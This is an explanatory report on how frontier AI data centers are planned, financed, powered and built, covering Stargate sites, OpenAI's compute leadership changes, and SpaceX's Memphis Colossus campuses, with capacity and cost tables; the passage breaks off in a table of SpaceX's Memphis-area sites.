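# The executives who build computing capacity for frontier AI labs

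## How a giant AI site is built and who is responsible for each step

A large AI data center is a group of buildings full of accelerators, chips specialised for AI arithmetic (Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best known), and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies train AI models there and run them for users. The biggest sites draw as much electricity as a city, so the industry measures them in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such sites through satellite images, permits and company filings, covered 99 of them in late November 2026. Their combined capacity was 15.7 GW of IT load, the power that the computers alone draw. Cooling and electrical losses bring the total to 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

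A fairly small group of executives decides where these sites go and is responsible for opening them on time. Some work at the companies that develop the strongest models, mainly OpenAI, SpaceX (which absorbed Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026), Meta, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Others work at the firms that lend to these companies, build for them or rent to them.

### Why labs want more compute

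Compute is the processing capacity that a lab uses to train and run its models. Labs buy more of it because models trained with more compute have generally turned out more capable. This is an observed pattern, and there is no guarantee that the next increase will help as much as the last, but labs have invested heavily in the expectation that it will continue. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the compute used to train frontier models grows around fivefold a year. Better chips and software keep making a given level of ability cheaper, but Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, finds that larger models have more than offset the savings. Labs also use many times as much compute on experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models as on the final training run.

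Labs also need computing capacity for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training, experiments and inference each took roughly a third of AI's power. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that, unlike with ordinary software, ten times the use costs the provider about ten times as much. ChatGPT went from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly a billion in June 2026. So a lab can need another gigawatt even if it has doubts about ever larger training runs.

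### From forecast to running site

Planning a site starts with a guess about demand, because labs often have to buy capacity before they know how much of it customers will want. Buying too much erodes margins, and buying too little sends customers to a rival, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Anthropic had too little that spring, and its paying users ran into limits and outages. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, worries about having too much. He has said that idle capacity can bankrupt a firm, and he plans with a range of scenarios, according to Machine Heart's *How AI Companies Spending Billions Solve the … Compute Dilemma*. Typically, a compute head works out how much capacity research and products will need, the finance head works out how much the company can afford, and the chief executive decides whether to take the risk.

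Hesitation is harmful because lead times are so long. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells data-center forecasts, says a site can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives under two years for the largest sites. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI counts from visible land clearing or construction, after much of the dealmaking and permitting.

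Securing land mostly means securing power. Distance from users hardly matters, because a model takes seconds to write a long answer and the signal crosses half the United States in about 12 milliseconds. The energy head, where a company has one, chooses between two sources of power, one of which is the public grid. To connect to the grid, the developer files a request, the utility studies it, and someone then has to build lines and a substation. The longest waits exceed ten years, according to Wharton Magazine. Gillett argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (2026) that America has enough electricity but struggles to get it to the right place. Part of the problem is that large transformers take an average of 128 weeks to arrive after they are ordered, according to a Wood Mackenzie survey reported in Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026). The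 building itself usually takes less time. Data-center demand is growing 19% a year and the grid 2%, according to Arshad's *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (2026).

The alternative is to generate power at the data center, usually with gas turbines. This can be much quicker, but turbines are now scarce too, and the plant needs air permits and a gas supply. At Oracle's planned New Mexico campus, the turbine permits stalled, the company switched to fuel cells, and the pipeline ran into a federal review. SemiAnalysis then moved its estimate of first power to 2029. Developers planned to use on-site power alone for only 3% of the data centers due in 2026, according to research by the data firm Sightline Climate, reported by Latitude Media. For many of the highest-profile sites, they plan to use both on-site and grid power.

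Local politics can also delay this step. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Orennia judged 191 GW of planned US capacity to be at new risk after the November 2026 midterm elections. Most of that capacity will not be canceled. Knuhtsen and colleagues find that opposition rarely stops a well-funded project. It does add months to permits and hearings, which can make the project miss a contract date.

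Raising the money falls to the finance head, or to a partnerships head where the money comes through a partner. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT load, $26 billion of it for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. Labs don't have that in cash, so they sign long leases and let others borrow against them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces one such chain at Lake Mariner, a site that will serve Anthropic:

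- TeraWulf, the developer, brings the site and the power and commits to finishing the buildings.
- Its project companies borrowed $3.2 billion from institutional investors at 7.75%, and they own the buildings.
- Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the finished space for an initial ten years, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack.
- Google, whose chips go inside, covers part of the investors' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

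Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the binding limit in the near term. The evidence does support that for Anthropic, with the qualification that most of the lending leaned on a stronger company's credit. When investors financed Anthropic's TPUs, they charged 5.75% on the largest block of debt that Broadcom guaranteed and 8.5% on the part that it did not. (The unguaranteed lenders also stand last in line for repayment, so the guarantee explains only some of the gap.)

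Once the money is in place, the data-center construction head takes over. OpenAI's job posting *Construction Manager, Industrial Compute* describes the work as coordinating thousands of workers across many trades, with as much as possible done in parallel. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that shortages of skilled labour and equipment now threaten even projects with big-tech backing. The shell is often easier to finish than the systems inside it. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius a first 50 megawatts (MW, a thousandth of a gigawatt) in four months. The walls went up very fast, but SemiAnalysis estimates that late suppliers and the electrical and cooling work stretched the job to ten or eleven months. That is still very quick by industry standards.

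The chip head chooses the accelerators and decides how to arrange them in racks and network them together. Much of this has to happen before construction, because the building's power and cooling depend on the chip. A standard Nvidia rack of 72 GPUs needs liquid cooling and draws over 100 kilowatts, around ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. A late change can therefore delay the rest of the project. Core Scientific, which was building for the cloud company CoreWeave in Denton, Texas, cited redesign work for a new generation of Nvidia chips as one reason for its delay. Epoch AI allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network.

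Commissioning is the testing done before handover. Engineers start up each piece of equipment, check that it works, and then run the power, cooling and control systems together. For the campuses it builds itself, OpenAI leads this work and hires outside firms for the test engineering, according to its *Commissioning Project Lead, Data Center Delivery*. Faults, missing documents or a late grid connection can halt progress at this stage, and the construction head is generally responsible until the operators accept the site.

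After that, responsibility returns to the compute head, whose staff maintain the hardware and divide it between research and customers. Spare power and cooling equipment keep the site running when a part fails. Operators traditionally aim for 99.999% uptime, or less than six minutes of interruption a year.

Real companies divide these responsibilities less neatly, so a job title alone is a poor guide to who is responsible for a late site. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* reported that the departed chief's duties are now split among at least three people, who run the data-center team, the build-and-delivery programme and data-center engineering.

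### Three ways to get capacity

A lab can commit to years of payments and have a partner, either a developer or a cloud company, raise the money and build the site to the lab's requirements. This is the main idea behind Stargate, OpenAI's programme with Oracle and SoftBank. The lab needs far less cash upfront, but it depends on its partners' schedules and credit, so its head of partnerships is unusually important.

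An AI company can build and own the site itself, as SpaceX and Meta do. It then controls the design and the pace, and its heads of construction and energy are responsible for most of the work. It also bears the full cost if demand falls short.

A lab can also rent from a cloud company, as Anthropic has usually done. This is the fastest option when the capacity already exists. In May 2026 Anthropic took over all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 in Memphis and expected access within the month. The drawback is that the provider may also be a competitor, as SpaceX is.

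These categories fit individual deals better than whole companies. OpenAI is hiring for self-built campuses near Savannah, Georgia, and Abilene, Texas, while Google and Microsoft build for themselves and rent to others.

### What a gigawatt buys

SpaceX's Memphis campus is a good example for the arithmetic because the company has disclosed its chip counts. Widely used figures for the campus are 1.29 GW of IT load and 670,000 accelerators, which match the sum of the two data centers Epoch AI lists there.

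Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists 340 MW and about 230,000 GPUs, and its *Colossus 2* lists 946 MW as of August 2026. SpaceX's stock-market filing describes at least 440,000 chips at Colossus 2, in batches of 110,000, 110,000 and at least 220,000. Epoch AI based the 946 MW largely on that filing, estimating the servers' power at about 830 MW and multiplying by 1.14 to include the rest of the computing equipment. Its separate estimates from the cooling and generating equipment visible on site were a little lower, at about 850 and 900 MW.

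| | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IT load | 340 MW | 946 MW | 1,286 MW |
| Accelerators | 230,000 | 440,000 | 670,000 |
| IT load per accelerator | 1.5 kW | 2.2 kW | 1.9 kW |
| Accelerators per GW | 676,000 | 465,000 | 521,000 |
| Compute per GW, in Nvidia H100 equivalents | 812,000 | 1,175,000 | 1,079,000 |

One gigawatt supports about 520,000 chips of the Memphis mix, at 1.9 kilowatts (kW) each, including their share of the servers and network. Colossus 2 fits about 30% fewer chips into a gigawatt than the other Memphis site but gets about 45% more compute out of them. Its chips are newer, so chip counts from different years don't compare well.

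The 1.29 GW figure is also out of date. By late November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which brings the campus total to about 1.59 GW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

A site drawing 1 GW all year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), since a year has 8,760 hours. Real sites average 60–80% of capacity, so a 1 GW site would use 5.3 to 7.0 TWh a year, not counting cooling.

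US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). A site drawing one gigawatt all year would add about 4.6% to that 192 TWh. The laboratory's central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of US electricity, within a range of 521 to 843 TWh. EPRI, an electricity research institute, forecasts 9–17% for 2030. EPRI uses construction and project plans while the laboratory uses chip and server shipments, so the overlap between their forecasts is mildly reassuring.

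### Planned, contracted and running gigawatts

Planned capacity may be no more than a press release or a request to a utility. Contracted capacity has a customer who has promised to pay, though the building may not exist yet, and running capacity can draw power today. Adding the three together counts the same site more than once. For example, Colossus 2 had 946 MW running in August and a planned total of 1,531 MW, which includes the 946 MW. Partners could also each announce the same capacity, as TeraWulf, Fluidstack and Anthropic could with the 378 MW at Lake Mariner.

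Projects also differ widely in their odds of completion. Fortune (2026) reported that the pipeline held 241 GW of data centers at the end of 2025, only a third of it under active development. Nearly 6 GW came online that year, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Developers often pursue several sites at once to see which gets power first, which inflates the queues. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing over 410 GW of requests from large users, on a grid whose record peak is about 85 GW.

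Much of the disagreement over delays is about which projects count as planned. Sightline Climate expected 30–50% of the large data centers due in 2026 to slip, with 16 GW planned worldwide and only 5 GW under construction. SemiAnalysis calls this badly wrong. Its own forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months, and it says it never counted most of the speculative projects. SemiAnalysis has a product to sell, but its objection to counting speculative projects as planned is fair.

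Even data centers that are certain to open use only about half of the grid connection they request, because of redundancy and maintenance. It therefore matters whether a figure in gigawatts measures average draw or grid connections. Berkeley's 649 TWh for 2030 corresponds to 74 GW of average draw, or 148 GW of grid connections.

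## OpenAI and its Stargate partners

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025 alongside Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, and Larry Ellison, Oracle's executive chairman (Gerut, 2025, *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project*). OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that intended to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. The announcement gave no figure in gigawatts, though TechRadar and others now describe the commitment as 10 GW.

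SoftBank took financial responsibility, with Son as chairman, and OpenAI took operational responsibility. Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX also put in equity, and Oracle was to build and operate the computing system with Nvidia and OpenAI. Safra Catz was Oracle's chief executive at the time. In September 2025 she handed over to co-chief executives Clay Magouyrk, who had run Oracle's cloud infrastructure, and Mike Sicilia.

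In practice, Stargate is more a label for a group of separate contracts than a single company. At most sites, a developer puts up the buildings and Oracle buys the chips. SoftBank is a financier and, through its subsidiary SB Energy, has also become a builder and landlord.

### Abilene

Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, is one of the world's largest AI data centers. Work on it began about eight months before the announcement. Lancium owns the land and electrical infrastructure, according to Data Center Observer. The infrastructure company Crusoe built the data centers. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* also lists Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, which helped finance them. Oracle leases the buildings, owns the chips inside and sells their computing capacity to OpenAI.

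According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the first of the site's eight buildings started running around September 2025, and each building holds about 103 MW of IT load. On 10 September 2026, Magouyrk told investors that Oracle had delivered six of the eight, or 618 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by 1 November. That would bring the total to 824 MW, with about as much computing power as a million Nvidia H100 chips, at a capital cost of $31.2 billion. Among the sites Epoch AI tracks, only SpaceX's Colossus 2 and Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic are larger.

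Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, so Epoch AI estimated it from how long an earlier building took. A similar estimate in the spring was slightly too early. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on 17 April, counted four buildings as operational, but five days later Oracle reported 200 MW of running capacity, the capacity of only two buildings. The 618 MW is therefore confirmed, and 824 MW is likely.

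At the White House, Ellison said that ten data centers were under construction in Abilene and ten more would follow, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle Launch $500B JV For AI Infrastructure Investment*. OpenAI planned to expand the site from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW, counting cooling and other loads, but by April 2026 it had decided to put the added capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the expansion with Crusoe. Lockwood, in *AI datacenters*, counts six undeveloped buildings that OpenAI and Oracle abandoned.

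### The other US sites

In April 2026 Epoch AI found activity at six more Stargate sites, none of them running yet. The figures below are for planned total power, including cooling.

| Site | Builder | Owner of the chips | Planned | Main power source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 2.2 GW | On-site gas |
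| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 1.2 GW | On-site, type unknown |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW | Grid |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW | Grid |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Under 0.3 GW | Grid (likely) |

Epoch AI expected every site except Lordstown, which had no date, to be complete in late 2028. Power is now the main reason to doubt the schedule at two of them. SemiAnalysis expected the New Mexico campus to get its first power only in 2029 because of trouble with its gas supply. In September, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still projected full size in late 2028, which now looks optimistic. ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026) reports that the Wisconsin campus may miss its planned start in the second half of 2027 because the regulator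 had not approved the power infrastructure it needs.

*Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW … Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reported that on 19 November the power company VoltaGrid received a permit for 620 gas engines, with a total capacity of 2,582 MW, to power OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County. VoltaGrid's previous permit covered 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs. The new permit's timing was fortunate for OpenAI, because the state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on pausing all data-center permits.

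Opposition has also reached other sites. Lordstown has banned future data centers, and the Michigan campus faces local resistance. On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, OpenAI published a set of commitments to the places where it builds. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, lists the main ones:

- OpenAI will pay in full for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers require, a promise it first made in January.
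- It will give financial assurances that protect other grid users if it cancels or delays a project.
- Its sites will draw less power when demand on the grid is particularly high.
- It will not ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, though it will still seek narrow protection for security information and trade secrets.
- It will publish construction plans and noise projections before work begins, set out the terms for each site in a "local compact", and report on progress every year.

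OpenAI also wants lawmakers to require some of these commitments from the whole industry. The promise to pay for power puts it at relatively little competitive disadvantage, since Anthropic made a similar one in February and Google did the same for a Wyoming site on the same day. The financial assurances could be worth more to residents, because a utility that builds for a canceled project may otherwise pass the bill to its other customers.

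### Who has run the work at OpenAI

Two data-center teams originally reported to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, according to iTiger's *OpenAI Appoints New Infrastructure Head Following Strategic Shift in Stargate Initiative*. Peter Hoeschele, a long-time employee and former Deloitte manager who helped start Stargate, ran one. Chris Malone, an engineer who had spent almost 12 years at Google and nearly five at Meta, ran the other as head of data centers.

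Keith Heyde led the search for sites. He had joined OpenAI in November 2024 from Meta, where he coordinated the supply chain for its first cluster of 100,000 GPUs, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI hires Meta's head of AI compute and storage supply chain*. Shamez Hemani worked on compute strategy and business development.

Sachin Katti joined OpenAI in November 2025 from Intel, where he was chief technology and AI officer. Brockman said Katti would work on "designing and building our compute infrastructure", according to Bloomberg's *Intel AI Chief Leaves for OpenAI After Less Than a Year* (2025). In March 2026 Katti took charge of Stargate, and OpenAI divided the work among three groups, responsible for the technical design of data centers, commercial partnerships, and facilities already in use. Hoeschele now reported to Katti and led the partnerships group.

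Hoeschele left within weeks, along with Hemani and a third compute leader, Anuj Saharan. Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026) reported on 11 April that all three were going to Meta. *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (Constantin, 2026) names Heyde instead of Saharan. Bloomberg's list is probably right, because Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Reshapes Compute Team as Three Executives Exit and Stargate UK Pauses* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson thanking "Peter, Shamez, and Anuj". *OpenAI’s Head Of Data Centers Chris Malone Departs Amid Leadership Changes* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that Heyde also left OpenAI in 2026, but it is less clear that he went to Meta.

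Malone left in August 2026 after about 17 months. *OpenAI Data Center Chief Departs Amid Latest Leadership Shake-Up* (Faridi, 2026) dates his arrival to March 2025, and The Org's *Chris Malone* page also lists 2025 as his start year, so the five months given in some accounts can't be right. Some weeks before he left, he began reporting to Katti instead of Brockman.

Katti announced in October that he too was leaving, with 15 November as his last day, and that he would stay on as an adviser. *Sachin Katti leaving OpenAI “to build something new”* (Kumar, 2026) quotes his claim that OpenAI had secured "double-digit gigawatts" of new capacity in the past year. That capacity is under contract, but most of it is years from running.

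His successor, Uday Ruddarraju, now leads the whole compute organisation. Ruddarraju studied in Hyderabad and moved to the United States in 2011 for a master's degree at the University of Minnesota, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Hyderabad’s Ruddarraju from CBIT is OpenAI Compute CTO* (2026). He worked at eBay, spent nearly six years at the trading app Robinhood, and then ran infrastructure engineering at xAI and X, where he helped train Grok 3 on 100,000 GPUs. He joined OpenAI in July 2025 as head of compute and infrastructure, according to Morris's *OpenAI Promotes Compute Infrastructure Leader to CTO Role*. He became chief technology officer for compute a year later.

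Ruddarraju's background is in running large clusters, but much of OpenAI's capacity depends on negotiating with partners. He acknowledged this in October, when he praised Katti's work on the commercial partnerships and said he would have to spend more time on them himself. His team includes Brent Mayo, also from xAI, who runs building and delivery, and Spas Lazarov, a former Apple director, who leads data-center engineering.

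Two other executives have a large say in what OpenAI can build. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, has to pay for it, and she told staff in August that OpenAI would go public in 2027 or sooner. Richard Ho, who leads chip development, also took over from Katti at GPT-Infra, a new business that applies OpenAI's models to work such as designing semiconductors.

It is unclear whether the changes in strategy led to the departures. The April ones came soon after the March reorganisation, but neither OpenAI nor Malone gave a reason for his exit. Brockman thinks every departure gets more scrutiny because of the attention on OpenAI.

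### Renting, leasing and building

OpenAI's strategy changed at least twice in 2026. The Information reported that the March reorganisation followed OpenAI's decision to rent more servers from large cloud providers instead of building its own data centres. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms its data centre chief left as it pivots to leasing* described a revived effort to lease entire facilities and interpreted it as a move away from construction.

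Leasing whole facilities brings OpenAI closer to running its own sites than the plan in March did. A lab that leases a facility has more control over what goes inside than one that rents servers, because the cloud company owns the rented chips and usually decides how to house them. The lab also usually commits to a leased building for longer.

OpenAI's $30 billion site in Georgia is the first that it designed and led itself, according to Constantin. A TechRadar headline gives the site's capacity as 3.2 GW, or about $9 billion per gigawatt. That is less than Epoch AI assumes for land, buildings and utility works alone, so the $30 billion probably doesn't include the chips.

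OpenAI's largest lease is for a campus in Ohio, which it agreed in August to rent from SB Energy. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) puts the planned capacity at 10 GW, while Constantin puts it at 8 GW. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of the lease and power payments, after earlier reports of a guarantee of around $250 billion. Like Google's backing at Lake Mariner, the guarantee lets SB Energy and its lenders rely on a stronger company's credit if OpenAI stops paying.

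None of this helps much with demand in the next few months. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that by September both companies were looking for sites of just 20–30 MW while the giant projects were under construction. Supplying one gigawatt would take about 40 sites of that size.

### The 2025 supply deals

Altman and his colleagues signed most of OpenAI's big supply deals in 2025. Some cover chips and others cloud services, so the same computing capacity can appear in more than one deal. In October 2026, Katti named all seven suppliers as partners, along with Google and the chipmaker Cerebras.

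| Supplier and its leader | Size | Terms in 2025 | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia (Jensen Huang) | 10 GW | Letter of intent; Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in stages | Invested $30 billion in February; guarantees payments in Ohio |
| AMD (Lisa Su) | 6 GW | Chip purchases; OpenAI can earn up to 160 million AMD shares | First gigawatt due from the second half of the year |
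| Broadcom (Hock Tan) | 10 GW | Joint development of chips that OpenAI designs | First systems due from the second half of the year |
| Oracle (Safra Catz) | 4.5 GW | Over $300 billion across about five years | Sites under construction in four states |
| Microsoft Azure (Satya Nadella) | $250 billion | Additional cloud purchases | Remains a partner |
| Amazon Web Services (Matt Garman) | $38 billion | Cloud services over seven years | Enlarged by $100 billion in February |
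| CoreWeave (Michael Intrator) | Up to $22.4 billion | Three successive cloud contracts | Remains a partner |

In October 2025, as part of a deal with OpenAI, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on supplying OpenAI's computing. That made it easier for OpenAI to sign with other suppliers, and it reached a deal with Amazon less than a week later.

Critics object that some of these suppliers are financing their own customer. Under the original Nvidia plan, Nvidia would invest in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems, so part of the investment would come back as sales. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, warned at the time that the deal would feed concerns about circular financing. The AMD deal has a similar effect, because OpenAI earns AMD shares as it buys AMD chips and could sell the shares to help pay for the chips. Such sales are weaker evidence of demand than ordinary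 sales. They also concentrate risk, since a supplier could lose both its investment and its orders if OpenAI ran short of money.

Friar answered in September 2025 that Nvidia's equity would only get the work started, and that OpenAI would pay for the chips as it deployed them. Altman pointed to revenue, which he expected to pass an annual rate of $20 billion by the end of 2025 and reach hundreds of billions by 2030. He also said OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers.

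The arithmetic partly supports Friar. Investing $100 billion across 10 GW works out to $10 billion per gigawatt, roughly a quarter of the cost on Epoch AI's assumptions, so most of the money would have had to come from elsewhere. But the Ohio guarantee makes the criticism harder to dismiss. Nvidia pays no cash under it as long as OpenAI keeps paying. If OpenAI stopped, the cause might well be a slump in AI spending that was also reducing Nvidia's sales.

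### Projects abroad

OpenAI's foreign projects are small next to the American ones, and Constantin notes that Europe barely features in what Ruddarraju has taken over.

- **United Arab Emirates:** G42, under its chief executive Peng Xiao, is building a planned 1 GW site in Abu Dhabi. The partners expected the first 200 MW in 2026.
- **Norway:** Nscale, led by Josh Payne, and the industrial group Aker, led by Øyvind Eriksen, announced a site near Narvik in July 2025. The original plan was for 230 MW and 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026.
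- **United Kingdom:** Nscale was also the partner for Stargate UK, which OpenAI paused in April 2026, as Analytics Insight reported.
- **India:** OpenAI and the Tata group, chaired by N. Chandrasekaran, announced a plan in February 2026 that would start at 100 MW and could grow to 1 GW.

### Altman's forecasts

Altman has long argued that computing power and energy will limit what AI can do. He told the US Senate in May 2025 that the cost of AI would eventually converge to the cost of energy. That September he wrote that he wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. In the autumn he said OpenAI had already committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years on a little over 30 GW of capacity.

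Altman presented a gigawatt a week as an aspiration. At that rate, OpenAI would add 52 GW a year, and about every five months it would add as much capacity as all the sites Epoch AI tracks combined (20.4 GW). Abilene, OpenAI's fastest large project, took nearly two and a half years to reach about 1.2 GW. Nothing OpenAI has built or signed since Altman's statement is close to a gigawatt a week.

OpenAI's planned compute spending has come down, though its annual rate has fallen less than the total. Kumar reports that OpenAI now aims to spend roughly $600 billion on compute by 2030, while Oladimeji reports a projection of around $750 billion. If both count from the start of 2026, they average $120 billion and $150 billion a year, compared with $175 billion a year for Altman's $1.4 trillion. Even the lower target would pay for a site like Abilene about every three months, based on Epoch AI's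 estimate of Abilene's cost.

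## SpaceX and Meta, which build and own their sites

SpaceX and Meta build most of their sites themselves, which is expensive. In September 2026, Epoch AI used a model to estimate the capital cost of SpaceX's Memphis campus at $48.7 billion (Heffernan, 2026, *Musk and Colossus*). Both companies also chose a new head for this work in 2026. SpaceX did so after reliability problems, while Meta's outgoing head gave no specific reason for leaving.

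### How xAI opened Colossus 1 in 122 days

In 2024 xAI put 100,000 Nvidia GPUs into service in Memphis, Tennessee, which it says took 122 days. Projects of that size usually take years, and Epoch AI allows 150 days for the fit-out alone.

xAI saved time at almost every step. It moved into an empty Electrolux factory instead of putting up a new building. The local grid could supply only a small part of the power at first, so the company brought in mobile gas turbines. It hired thousands of contractors, who laid cooling pipes, power lines and network cables in the same area at the same time instead of waiting for each trade to finish. It also left much of the backup power and cooling for later.

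Most of what is known about the drawbacks comes from The Information, whose reporting 杨 summarises in *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*. Musk's first two data centers opened with a fraction of the redundancy that other large cloud companies install, so one broken part could stop a whole cluster. Frequent early power failures made researchers pause projects for hours and lose some training progress. (A training run saves a copy of the model at intervals, and after a crash it restarts from the last copy, losing the work done since.) Staff also had a lot of freedom to choose equipment, and the resulting mix of specifications made the sites less stable.

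For a young company trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google, getting the chips running months earlier was probably worth losing some hours of training. The tradeoff is worse once other companies are paying to use the site.

### The change of managers

Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replaced Dan Rowland with Wesley Salandro as head of the data-center team in late June 2026. Rowland, who had worked on Tesla's Dojo supercomputer and for a time reported directly to Musk, left soon afterwards. Salandro had spent more than seven years at SpaceX and had been vice president of production for its Falcon rockets and Dragon spacecraft. Logan McConnell, from the company's Starbase launch site, also joined the data-center team. IT之家's *消息称SpaceX数据中心出现工程、稳定性问题，马斯克调整建设团队* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information, links the reshuffle to engineering and stability problems. Some sites had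 run for months without backup cooling or power.

Many of the people who had built the Memphis sites then left. According to The Information, they included:

- Jake Palmer, who was responsible for physical infrastructure
- Tiffany Wilson, who ran procurement
- Pablo Mendoza, who ran finance
- Logan Beach, who ran data-center security
- Brent Mayo, the site construction manager, who went to OpenAI
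- Aakash Verma, a project engineer at the Southaven power plant, who also went to OpenAI
- Liz Balke, who worked on data-center design and is now at Anthropic

In September, construction work accidentally disrupted a power line and caused an outage at a large Memphis data center. SpaceX said the outage took some Grok models offline and affected Anthropic and Google, which rent computing capacity from the company. Musk promised corrective action.

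The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion* reports that the new managers are adding backup power and cooling, testing more thoroughly before a site opens and relying less on temporary equipment. They have also added a layer of middle management and given staff less freedom to buy equipment. To fill staffing gaps, SpaceX asked its rocket and Starlink engineers to volunteer for six to eight weeks. More than 1,300 did, and over 300 joined within about a month. In October the company was still seeking volunteers, offering a 20% pay premium for six-week assignments, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026).

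The capacity figures show no clear slowdown so far. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 rose by 300 MW between August and late November. But much of the equipment behind that increase was probably on order before Salandro arrived, so 2027 will be a better test.

### The leases to Anthropic and Google

Colossus 1 turned out to be awkward for training Grok, the company's own AI model. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble linking the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away. Signals took too long to travel between the sites, the network equipment was ageing, and the building held several generations of Nvidia chips.

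All of these matter in training because thousands of chips work on one model and have to exchange results constantly. Faster chips wait for slower ones, and every chip waits for the network. Inference is less affected, since separate groups of chips can answer separate users. SpaceX's newer sites use one generation of chips, Nvidia's Blackwell.

SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, which is about $44 million per megawatt of IT load. The energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that AI data centers can earn $10–12 million per megawatt, so either Anthropic was paying a large premium for immediate access or the payment covers more than this one site. The payment would come to $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of the $7.56 billion in revenue SpaceX's AI segment reported for the third quarter of 2026.

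Google also rents capacity from SpaceX. SpaceX now earns much of its AI revenue from Google and Anthropic, whose models compete with Grok.

### Musk's targets for 2027

SpaceX reported 1.7 GW of nameplate capacity (the maximum its sites are rated for) on 30 September 2026, up from 1.4 GW three months earlier. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told investors in October to expect 2.5 to 3 GW by the end of the year.

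Musk's targets are far higher. On SpaceX's first earnings call, in August, he spoke of 10 GW in 2027, and the company has since raised the figure to about 13 GW. *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap* (Strebig, 2026) reports a different number from the same call, 20 GW of energy demand by 2027, 15 GW of it from a power plant. The figures may measure different things, such as computing load and total power supply.

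Even if 13 GW is the total for the end of 2027 rather than that year's addition, SpaceX would need to add another 11.3 GW in the 15 months after September. That is about 0.75 GW a month, compared with 0.1 GW a month in the third quarter.

SemiAnalysis nevertheless thinks SpaceX can do it. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) counted 3.6 GW under construction in early November and identified sites for more than 9 GW. They expect Colossus 2 to gain nearly 2 GW in just under a year. A building called Minihard took about five months, and they expect another, on a plot they call the Gun Range, to take about four. If the shells go up that fast, SpaceX could start many of them well into 2027 and still finish by the end of the year.

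Strebig lists five data centers in and around Memphis as of September:

| Site | Place | Status in September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 1 | Memphis, Tennessee | Running |
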